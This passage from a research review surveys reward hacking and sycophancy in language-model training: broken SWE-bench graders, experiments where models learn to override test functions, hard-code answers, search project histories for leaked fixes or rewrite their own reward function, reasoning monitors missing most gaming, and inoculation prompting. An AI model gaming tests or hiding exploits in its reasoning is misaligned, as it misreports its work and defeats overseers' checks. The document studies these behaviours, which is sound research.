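SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to real software. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the change. It proposes a change, called a patch, which counts as correct if it passes a hidden set of tests. The programmers' original change is the reference solution, or *gold patch*.

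SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that experts had already screened for faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. Because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, these rates don't apply to the other 362. Even if none of those had a flaw, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

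OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers who looked at the same suspect tasks counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Most of these flaws cause correct work to fail. Loopholes, where tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, were the main problem in only 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro according to the automated review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Overly strict tests can also encourage gaming, because if an honest solution can't pass, only a model that has memorized the expected answer, or finds it somewhere, can earn the reward. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible.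 In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its reasoning. A training environment with such a test would reward recall over problem-solving.

Both audits concern evaluations, whose scores do not train the model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked data that developers had used for training. One set consists of 5,016 records of an AI agent fixing bugs, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of the patches with the gold patches by running both, and found that 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the bug report describes. Many differences were harmless, such as a different order of items. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. In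 a second public training set, the share was 5.4%. Further language-model reviews of the first set put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the verdicts.

Some of these wrong fixes are probably honest mistakes that the tests missed. Others are plainly gaming, such as a patch that detected the test's random-number seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. Training on such records reinforces both kinds of fix.

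How flawed a grader looks also depends on which model is used to test it. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find patches that would pass the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. On 22.4% of the tasks, it found one that passed and behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, found one on 57.8% of the tasks with the same tests. A grader that seems sound when developers test it with one model may therefore have loopholes that a later model finds.

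### The same training with and without the flaw

The cleanest experiments change only the grader. In one, published in December 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a single loophole. The grader called a function that ran the tests, and the model's code could replace that function with one that always passed. The instructions named the function but did not say it could be replaced. The model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. After training, it gamed 79% of the problems that had the loophole, whereas the original model had gamed or tried to game 0.09%.

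The researchers then ran the same training without the loophole. When they tested the resulting model on problems where the loophole was open, it gamed almost none of them. In this setting, correct rewards kept the model from learning to game problems.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, made the same kind of comparison on three tasks. They trained each of three open models twice from the same starting point, once with a reward that matched the task's intent and once with a reward that contradicted it. The last two columns of the table give the range of gaming rates across the three models.

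| Task | Correct reward goes to | Wrong reward goes to | Gaming after correct reward | Gaming after wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing within a word limit | Staying within it | Exceeding it | 0% | 100% |
| Scoring two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | Favoring the response from Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Programming | Passing all tests | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

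On average, 5% of responses counted as gaming after training with the correct reward and 87% after training with the wrong one. The 5% comes entirely from the programming task and may not be gaming. Yan and Hewitt label a program as gaming if it passes some tests and fails others, but an ordinary bug can produce the same result.

The wrong rewards in this study are more extreme than an ordinary loophole, which rewards honest work as well as gaming. Here, a correct program received no reward. The high rates therefore show how reliably models learn to follow a reward that contradicts the instructions, not how often they would discover a loophole when honest work would also be rewarded.

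In the study, another language model read the reasoning that the policies wrote before answering and flagged only 18% of the gaming responses. In the word-limit task, that reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit, even though the answers could be three times too long. Developers who read the reasoning to find errors in their rewards would have missed most of those errors.

These comparisons support the view that gaming comes from fixable errors, but the researchers had advantages that commercial developers lack. They knew the flaw because they had introduced it, and Qwen3-4B had almost never gamed before. Commercial developers have to find the flaws first, often in thousands of environments, and may start from a model that has already learned to exploit some of them.

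### Partial repairs

A repair can also be incomplete. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. An honest attempt passes with probability $s$, and a gaming attempt gets past the repaired grader with probability $e$. Gaming has a higher average reward whenever $e > s$. If the repair lowers $e$ from 100% to 10%, honest attempts have the higher average reward on tasks that the model can solve more than 10% of the time, but gaming still has the higher average reward on harder tasks.

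A penalty $P$ for detected gaming changes the average reward for gaming to

$$e - (1-e)P$$

With $e = 0.1$, a penalty above 0.11 makes gaming worse than certain failure. Even an imperfect detector can therefore remove the incentive to game, as long as the penalty more than cancels the reward and is rarely applied to honest work.

In one run of the Qwen3-4B experiment, the penalty was too small. A wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.5, and passing added another 3 points. A detector with 90% accuracy removed those 3 points from the gaming responses it caught, so gaming earned 0.5 nine times in ten and 3.5 otherwise. The average of 0.8 was still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and gaming spread. With a perfect detector, the same penalty kept gaming near zero.

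The researchers also tried discarding the detected responses, so that training neither rewarded nor punished them. Even with a perfect detector, the gaming rate was still 0.9%, and attempts to replace the test function became more common. Some responses with such an attempt also contained a correct solution, so the detector correctly did not flag them, and training could still reinforce the attempts.

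Repairing the tests is hard. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known wrong patches, but 61.9% of them failed on the gold patch, which is the reference solution. Training with those tests would have replaced one grader error with another. A second language model judged whether each new test blocked its target patch. Rajan then ran the tests, which could confirm or refute 61 of the favorable verdicts, and found that 30 of those were wrong. Only one of seven tasks that the judge reported as repaired had actually been repaired.

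Checking by execution worked much better. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set, Rajan obtained a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Each test is only certain to block the patch it was checked against, so another wrong patch may still pass. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version once each and still found 23 whose tests could be gamed.

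*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied 100 rounds of alternating training and patching in five simulated environments modeled on historical rules. After each round of training, new constraints were added against the loopholes found so far. Scores leveled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many constraints blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, and later outputs often used the same mechanism less obviously. The paper concludes that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function itself. A developer who counted only the recognizable exploits in such a run could have thought exploitation was declining when it was becoming better hidden.

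### After the loophole is gone

The controlled comparisons show that a sound grader can keep gaming from developing. But if a developer discovers a flaw late, the model has already earned rewards by gaming, and repairing the grader doesn't undo that training.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming. The model then occasionally rewrote its own reward function on a task it had not trained on. Correcting the rewards on the early tasks and retraining the model not to game them made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

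More recently, Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine released models 20 hard tasks from large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Each project's stored history normally contains the later fix, and models had found such fixes there on other benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from such histories. Gui removed every later change from the projects and blocked the network, so the models had no answer to find. They could read files but not modify them.

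Nearly every model looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history first, then parts of its internal storage that programmers rarely need, and then the rest of the machine. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models in the main comparison, which included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, made such an attempt. Gui found no gaming by the ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, and considers its one search ordinary engineering on that task. Gui did not test any GPT models.

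These results don't give a typical rate of gaming, since Gui chose tasks that were hard enough to provoke it. The definition of gaming is also broad enough that listing the software installed on the machine can count in the most serious category, though a programmer might do that for many reasons. The system prompt asked the models to act as coding agents, and a human programmer with that job might well check whether someone had already fixed the bug. The clearest cases are runs where the model recognized that it was being tested. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project, then went looking for it.

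The repaired environment stopped the searches from succeeding. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash tried several ways to get the published fix, found them all closed and worked out a solution from the code. If this had been a training run and the solution had passed, the model would have earned the full reward, because the tests grade only the final program. Closing the leak removes the reward for finding the answer without penalizing the search. Further training in the repaired environment might therefore weaken the search habit only slowly, much as a reward that favors neither agreement nor correction leaves sycophancy at its starting level.

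Gui argues that the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answers. Two developers' reports show that this happens in training. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that retrieved fixes from project histories and copied finished code that earlier builds had left behind. Its developers removed the leaks and protected the test files from changes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model tended toward gaming in early experiments. Its developers looked for leaked solutions in the environments and used a separate agent to probe for remaining weaknesses. They also trained the model on examples in which it reconsiders a gaming attempt and returns to the task as specified.

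The models Gui tested included MiMo-V2.6 Flash, from the same series, which still searched for answers on several tasks. The habit may have persisted after the repairs, or the repairs may have missed some leaks. The model could also have learned from public text how coding benchmarks work and where their answers tend to be. Distinguishing these explanations would require training the same model again without the leaks, as the Qwen3-4B researchers did on a small scale.

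Most of the evidence on gaming in commercial models also doesn't show whether reward errors caused it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models, and they report that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases gaming. That increase could come from errors in the rewards or from misgeneralization from correct rewards. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't establish the cause either. Researchers know what caused the gaming in the small experiments because they controlled the rewards. For released models, reward errors are only an inferred cause, though a plausible one given the leaks that developers have reported.

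### The same rewards under different instructions

Gaming can also affect behavior outside graded tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable graders. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to game also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, which the graders had never rewarded. The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found was *inoculation prompting*, which leaves the graders unchanged and adds an instruction during training saying that gaming is acceptable. The models still learned to game but did not become more broadly harmful.

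Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and 103 programming problems. They altered the tests so that the expected answers were wrong, and the system prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway. In the runs where the model learned to game the tests, it did so almost every time by the end. For comparison, they trained models in a version of the environment with every known vulnerability patched.

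They then scored the models on ten measures of harmful behavior. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant that can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had learned to game scored clearly higher than those trained in the patched environment. Models that had gamed under an instruction such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that had never learned to game.

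The inoculated models were rewarded by the same faulty tests and gamed just as thoroughly in training, so errors in the reward don't alone determine how far the damage spreads. This is probably because a model that games with permission is following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to ignore what its users want. Patching the environment also prevented the spread, and it prevented the gaming, which the instruction did not.

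Giving the model permission to game before this training did not reduce its harmful behavior. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described gaming as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterward the model spoke well of gaming, even when challenged. But once it had learned to game, its scores for harmful behavior were between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to game without the documents. The model's stated view of gaming was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from a flawed grader. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between gaming and bad behavior instead of replacing it. They used one model and relatively few documents, so a larger effort might have a different result.

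The evidence is mixed on whether inoculation also stops the gaming itself once the instruction is removed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models had to build arithmetic expressions, and the instructions told them that they could overwrite the checker. They did so in nearly 100% of cases during training and almost never after the instruction was removed. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as gaming that depended on the prompt rather than a general habit. Results varied more in the Qwen3-4B experiment, where some inoculated runs gamed rarely afterward and others almost always. Jose and Stastny also mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which inoculation gave no measurable protection against wider harmful behavior.

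Prohibiting gaming may not prevent it if the grader still rewards it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with a grader that had three known loopholes, which they described in the system prompt. Some versions of the prompt asked the models to use the loopholes, and others prohibited it. The prohibitions delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate. A stricter grader, used only to check the results, passed almost none of the programs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that telling already trained models not to exploit their environment substantially reduces gaming but does not end it.

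Hu and colleagues also tested models they had not trained on the flawed grader. As references, they gave these models programs that a model that had learned to game had written for other tasks. Given ten such programs, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a gaming solution 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%. Claude Opus 5 did so 17% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. The exploit was in a configuration file that looked like ordinary testing code, so some models may have copied it without recognizing what it did. When the exploit was a bare command to exit before the tests finished, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it only 19% of the time.

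The models were not trained during these tests, so those that copied the exploit had not learned it from a reward in the experiment. Repairing the graders used in a model's own training would not necessarily prevent this kind of gaming, because the model can copy it from another model's code. Hu and colleagues also had the coding model or a separate model review the code before submission. This reduced the number of exploits that got through, but the separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

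## Unintended behavior under correct rewards

Repairing a grader stops it from rewarding gaming, but some unwanted behavior may occur even when rewards are correct. A model could acquire sycophancy in pretraining. It could learn a rule that earns full reward in training but fails elsewhere. Or it could reason about cheating and then answer honestly, so that rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning.

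### Sycophancy before RLHF

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. Nobody has rated its responses, so any sycophancy it shows can't come from rater error.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models a short biography in which a user states an opinion, followed by a question with two possible answers. Larger models sided with the user much more often than smaller ones, and models with no RLHF did so about as often as models with varying amounts of it. Perez and colleagues thought this might be expected, because sites such as Reddit contain many conversations between people who share a view.

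In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests, which covers opinions about language research, on OpenAI's base models. The models gave the user's side an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would be neutral, and larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did side with the user.

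The two studies measured agreement differently. Perez and colleagues counted the questions on which the model preferred the user's answer, while nostalgebraist averaged the probability the model gave that answer. A model that gives the user's answer a 54% probability on every question would score 100% by the first method and 54% by the second. But when nostalgebraist switched to counting, the results hardly changed. Anthropic's prompts also ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words raised one OpenAI base model's score from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered another's from 53.5% to 52.6%. A reader suspected that Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but one of the Anthropic study's authors had said that it had not. The most likely remaining explanation is that the companies' models really differed, perhaps because of their pretraining text.

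Sycophancy can also grow between pretraining and RLHF. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared Google's PaLM models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers to written instructions. After tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three small open models at each stage of training, using copies their developers had released. The developers pretrained each model, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then trained it on preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The table gives the share of sycophantic responses on three tests. In the first, a user argues against a correct answer. The second reuses the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues,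 where 50% is neutral. The third measures how often advice validates users too readily, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback on facts | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback on facts | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback on facts | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
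| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

All three base models sided with the user on opinions more than 70% of the time, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' result than to nostalgebraist's. Most of the sycophancy in advice appeared by the end of SFT. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points.

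The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final training round, when the rewards came from automatic checks rather than preferences. The study doesn't establish that those checks were free of errors, but it isn't obvious why rewarding verifiable answers would encourage agreement with a user's politics.

These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in SFT. The small models could have learned those models' raters' preference for agreement by imitating these answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it could not trace this influence.

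### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026; a different Yao) attributes the disagreement over base models largely to treating two behaviors as one. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models from five families in two setups. In the first, the prompt includes a multiple-choice question and a claim such as "I think the answer is B." In the second, the user objects after the model has answered.

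They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the one the claim names. With $p_0$ for the probabilities before the claim and $p_s$ for those after it, the *push* is

$$\text{push} = \ln\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)} - \ln\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The first term is the lead of the model's own answer over $x$, and the model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as that lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 30%. The lead is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, so a push of 1 changes the answer. If later training makes these probabilities 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6, and even a push of 3 doesn't change the answer. Someone who counted changed answers would call the trained model less sycophantic, although the claim's push was three times as large.

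Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared the effects of pairs of suggestions on each base model and its released descendant. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both models. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But part of the effect is not deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

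When a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. Tülu 3 was most prone to this right after SFT, and preference training reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every training stage.

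Differences in the rebuttals may explain why this seems to contradict the table, where base models did badly under pushback. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3's base model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used rebuttals that escalated from plain disagreement to justifications and citations, and the model gave in to 59% of them. A base model may treat such justifications and citations like any other claim in its prompt. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the model mostly kept its answers, but it switched about half the time once the objection named another answer.

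Two other findings about the origins of sycophancy are also compatible, because a model needs some way to represent flattery to predict human writing, whether or not it flatters anyone itself. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models are generally swayed much less than their alignment-tuned versions by hints, mislabeled examples and fake earlier answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that patterns of activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy formed in OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still be used to steer the finished model.

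So some sycophancy exists before any rater is involved. These studies don't show whether it would survive accurate feedback, because none of them trained a model on a reward that consistently favored correcting the user.

### A rule that fits every reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of misgeneralization in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The reward was correct each time, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

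The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but it would have bumped into the coin by accident in about 55.5% of them. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

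Because "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same rewards throughout training, which rule the network learned depended on which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute relies on simpler features or provides more frequent guidance.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. This change added very little incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55% of the time in those levels, it loses at most 45% of the reward there, or 0.9% of the total. More accurate scoring of the other 98% of levels could not have had this effect, because their scores were already correct.

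A few varied training cases are not always enough to prevent an agent from learning an unintended rule. In a maze game, an agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going there did not always earn the reward. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether color or shape mattered, so the reward was correct but did not fully specify the goal.

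*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. It requires that the model could still do the intended task, which excludes models that break in a new situation. One agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe its rewards.

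Their clearest language-model case uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was prompted to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ after asking the user for any unknown values. The prompt included ten examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Given $6 + 2$, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had told it. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. The setup used no reward, and the examples contained no mistakes.

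Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, which they describe as trying to be informative even when the information is harmful. This case is harder to judge because human raters supplied the feedback, and nobody can verify their ratings as easily as a coin's position.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* trained PaLM models on examples in which a statement's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion, the equivalent for sycophancy of moving the coin. Large enough models then stopped agreeing with users who endorsed plainly false sums. On questions without a correct answer, the models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often. Changing the training examples is the right remedy for misgeneralization, but it might equally well override a habit with another cause.

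### Sycophancy from pairs that don't reward it

The preference data for OLMo 3 offers a closer parallel to CoinRun. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

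The preference data contained no obvious source for this behavior. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was typically asking for an update that the model had missed. Blank and colleagues also had a language model check all the pairs for agreement. When only one response in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. A reader checking the labels one by one would have concluded that they mostly rewarded accuracy.

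The cause was which model had written each response. In nearly half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

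The rule "respond as the large model would" fits these labels very well, and the implied reward that best explains them is

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y)}{p_{\text{small}}(y)}$$

For giving in to a challenge, this is roughly $\ln 22.5$, or 3.1, even though no preference pair compares giving in with standing firm. Correct preferences about other things taught the policy to imitate the large model, including its sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of models, the log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

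Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but this did not reduce it, because the signal was spread across the data. Pairs made by choosing responses from a varied pool of models raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did.

This test of correct labels is imperfect, because the labels for the large and small model's responses came from an assumption about which model is better, and some were surely wrong. But these errors can't easily explain the result, because the labels discouraged agreement when a premise was false. The finding also limits what can be concluded from *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where the same stage of OLMo 3's training raised sycophancy by only 3.3 points on a pushback test. Whether preference training matters seems to depend heavily on how the user objects.

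### Honest answers after reasoning about gaming

In CoinRun, the test levels differed from the training levels. In a 2025 experiment, training only on examples with honest answers increased gaming on new problems of the same kind.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems together with their tests. One test per problem had a wrong expected answer. A correct program fails that test, so to pass them all the model has to *special-case* its program, which means making it return the wrong answer for that particular input. In a system prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, the model special-cased 28% of its programs.

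Next, the researchers sampled ten responses to each problem, used a language model to identify the special-cased ones, and kept only the honest programs. One researcher checked many by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs that the language model had missed, which left 146 examples. The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these honest responses, but without the system prompt that had encouraged gaming.

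After training, the model gamed significantly more often than before on unseen problems from the same set. When the researchers trained it on its honest responses but kept the original prompt, it gamed less. The increase therefore came from the change of prompt combined with something in the responses other than their final answers.

The model's written reasoning is the most likely source of the unintended behavior. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, the program had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noted the mistake, considered adding a condition to get around it, and wrote a correct program. Training on this example teaches the model to write the correct program, but also to consider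 a workaround when nobody has suggested one.

An example with invented figures shows how this can increase gaming. Suppose that with the encouraging prompt, the model considers special-casing in 56% of its responses and does it in half of those, so it games in 28% of responses. The other 72% are honest, but 39% of these honest examples (28 of the 72 points) still contain the suspicious reasoning. Without the prompt, the model originally reasons this way in only 10% of responses and games in 5%. Training it to imitate the honest examples without the prompt raises the share of suspicious reasoning from 10% to 39%. Even if the model now acts on this reasoning only 30% of the time because every example ended honestly, gaming more than doubles to 12%. If the prompt stays in place, the same examples lower the share of suspicious reasoning from 56% to 39%, and gaming falls.

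The same arithmetic fits the results for other models. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses without the prompt. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed often before this training. When a model's reasoning already considers special-casing most of the time, training on similar reasoning changes it little, and the honest endings have more effect. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it.

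Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait to another model with the same starting point through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Subliminal learning alone should not have affected models with a different starting point, but in these comparisons GPT-4o-mini's responses affected those models too. It may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

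### Whether reward reinforces reasons

One of the researchers had argued since 2022 that reward should not be thought of as a goal the model adopts. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, including any that were unnecessary or undesirable. The mathematics supports a modest version of this. If a response consists of reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $y$, then

$$\ln \pi(z, y \mid x) = \ln \pi(z \mid x) + \ln \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

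When training makes the whole response more probable, a reward for the answer generally also reinforces the reasoning written before it.

A reader of the experiment pointed out that this is weaker than the claim about computations. Training changes the network in whatever way most easily makes the same words more probable, which does not necessarily strengthen the internal process that originally produced them. The experiment shows an effect of written reasoning but does not test the stronger claim.

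The dataset was also small, and the effect appeared only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They reported that honest examples without the prompt encouraging gaming produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on gaming examples. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the prompt and so partly taught the model to game when told to.

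The most important limitation is that the experiment used supervised training, not reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model trains under the same prompt it responded to. If thinking about special-casing leads to fewer honest answers, a correct reward will then make such thinking rarer, as it did in the example with the prompt left in place. The researchers say their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why today's leading models game their tasks.

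Something similar can still happen when a response contains both a gaming attempt and a correct solution, as some did in the Qwen3-4B experiment.

The researchers later used the change of prompt as a remedy, which they call *recontextualization*. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages gaming, and is then trained on them as if they had answered a prompt that permits it. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt would let it do otherwise. The researchers report that recontextualization reduced the gaming and sycophancy that models learned from flawed training signals, without correcting the signals. It resembles inoculation prompting, except that the model doesn't see the permissive prompt when it writes its responses.

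### What a reward can be correct about

One could object that the labels in this experiment were not perfect, because they were based only on the final program. A reward that also took the reasoning into account would have given a lower score to a response whose reasoning included a plan to get around a test, so the experiment could be another case of feedback error.

The objection is valid but limited. The suspicious reasoning was visible, and a stricter filter could have removed much of it. If gaming then stopped rising, developers would know to score the reasoning as well as the answer. The researchers similarly conclude that it may be necessary to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

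It's not clear what a correct score for reasoning would be. A careful programmer should notice that a test is wrong, and might reasonably mention that special-casing would pass it before deciding not to special-case. Yan and Hewitt found that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Penalizing suspicious reasoning might also teach a model to game without writing about it.

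The objection is weaker against misgeneralization, because no score for the agent's moves on the original CoinRun levels could have distinguished the two rules. Likewise, correcting the labels on OLMo 3's preference pairs one at a time would not have revealed that the preferred responses came from a model that gives in easily.

A claim that a reward is correct should specify what the reward is correct about. If it only has to be right about final answers, the GPT-4o-mini experiment is a small but real example of gaming that increased without reward errors. The experiment doesn't count if the reward must also be right about the written reasoning, and nobody has yet run a version that would. A still stricter definition, which calls a reward correct only if training on it produces the intended behavior everywhere, is less useful because it would settle the question without any experiment, as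 the narrow definition of reward hacking does.

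## When raters are less capable than the model they judge

In the experiments with correct rewards, somebody always knew the right answer. The CoinRun researchers had placed the coin themselves, and anyone can run a program on a test. People who rate a long technical report, or a proof in a field they don't know, have no comparable way to check the answer. If they can't tell a sound answer from a convincing wrong one, they give both the same score. The reward then contains an error that the raters can't identify and would probably repeat if they looked again.

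Raters in this situation would choose the correct answer if they could recognize it. Their preference for agreement is a separate problem, because it can lead them to choose flattery even when they know the facts.

### What a hidden flaw is worth

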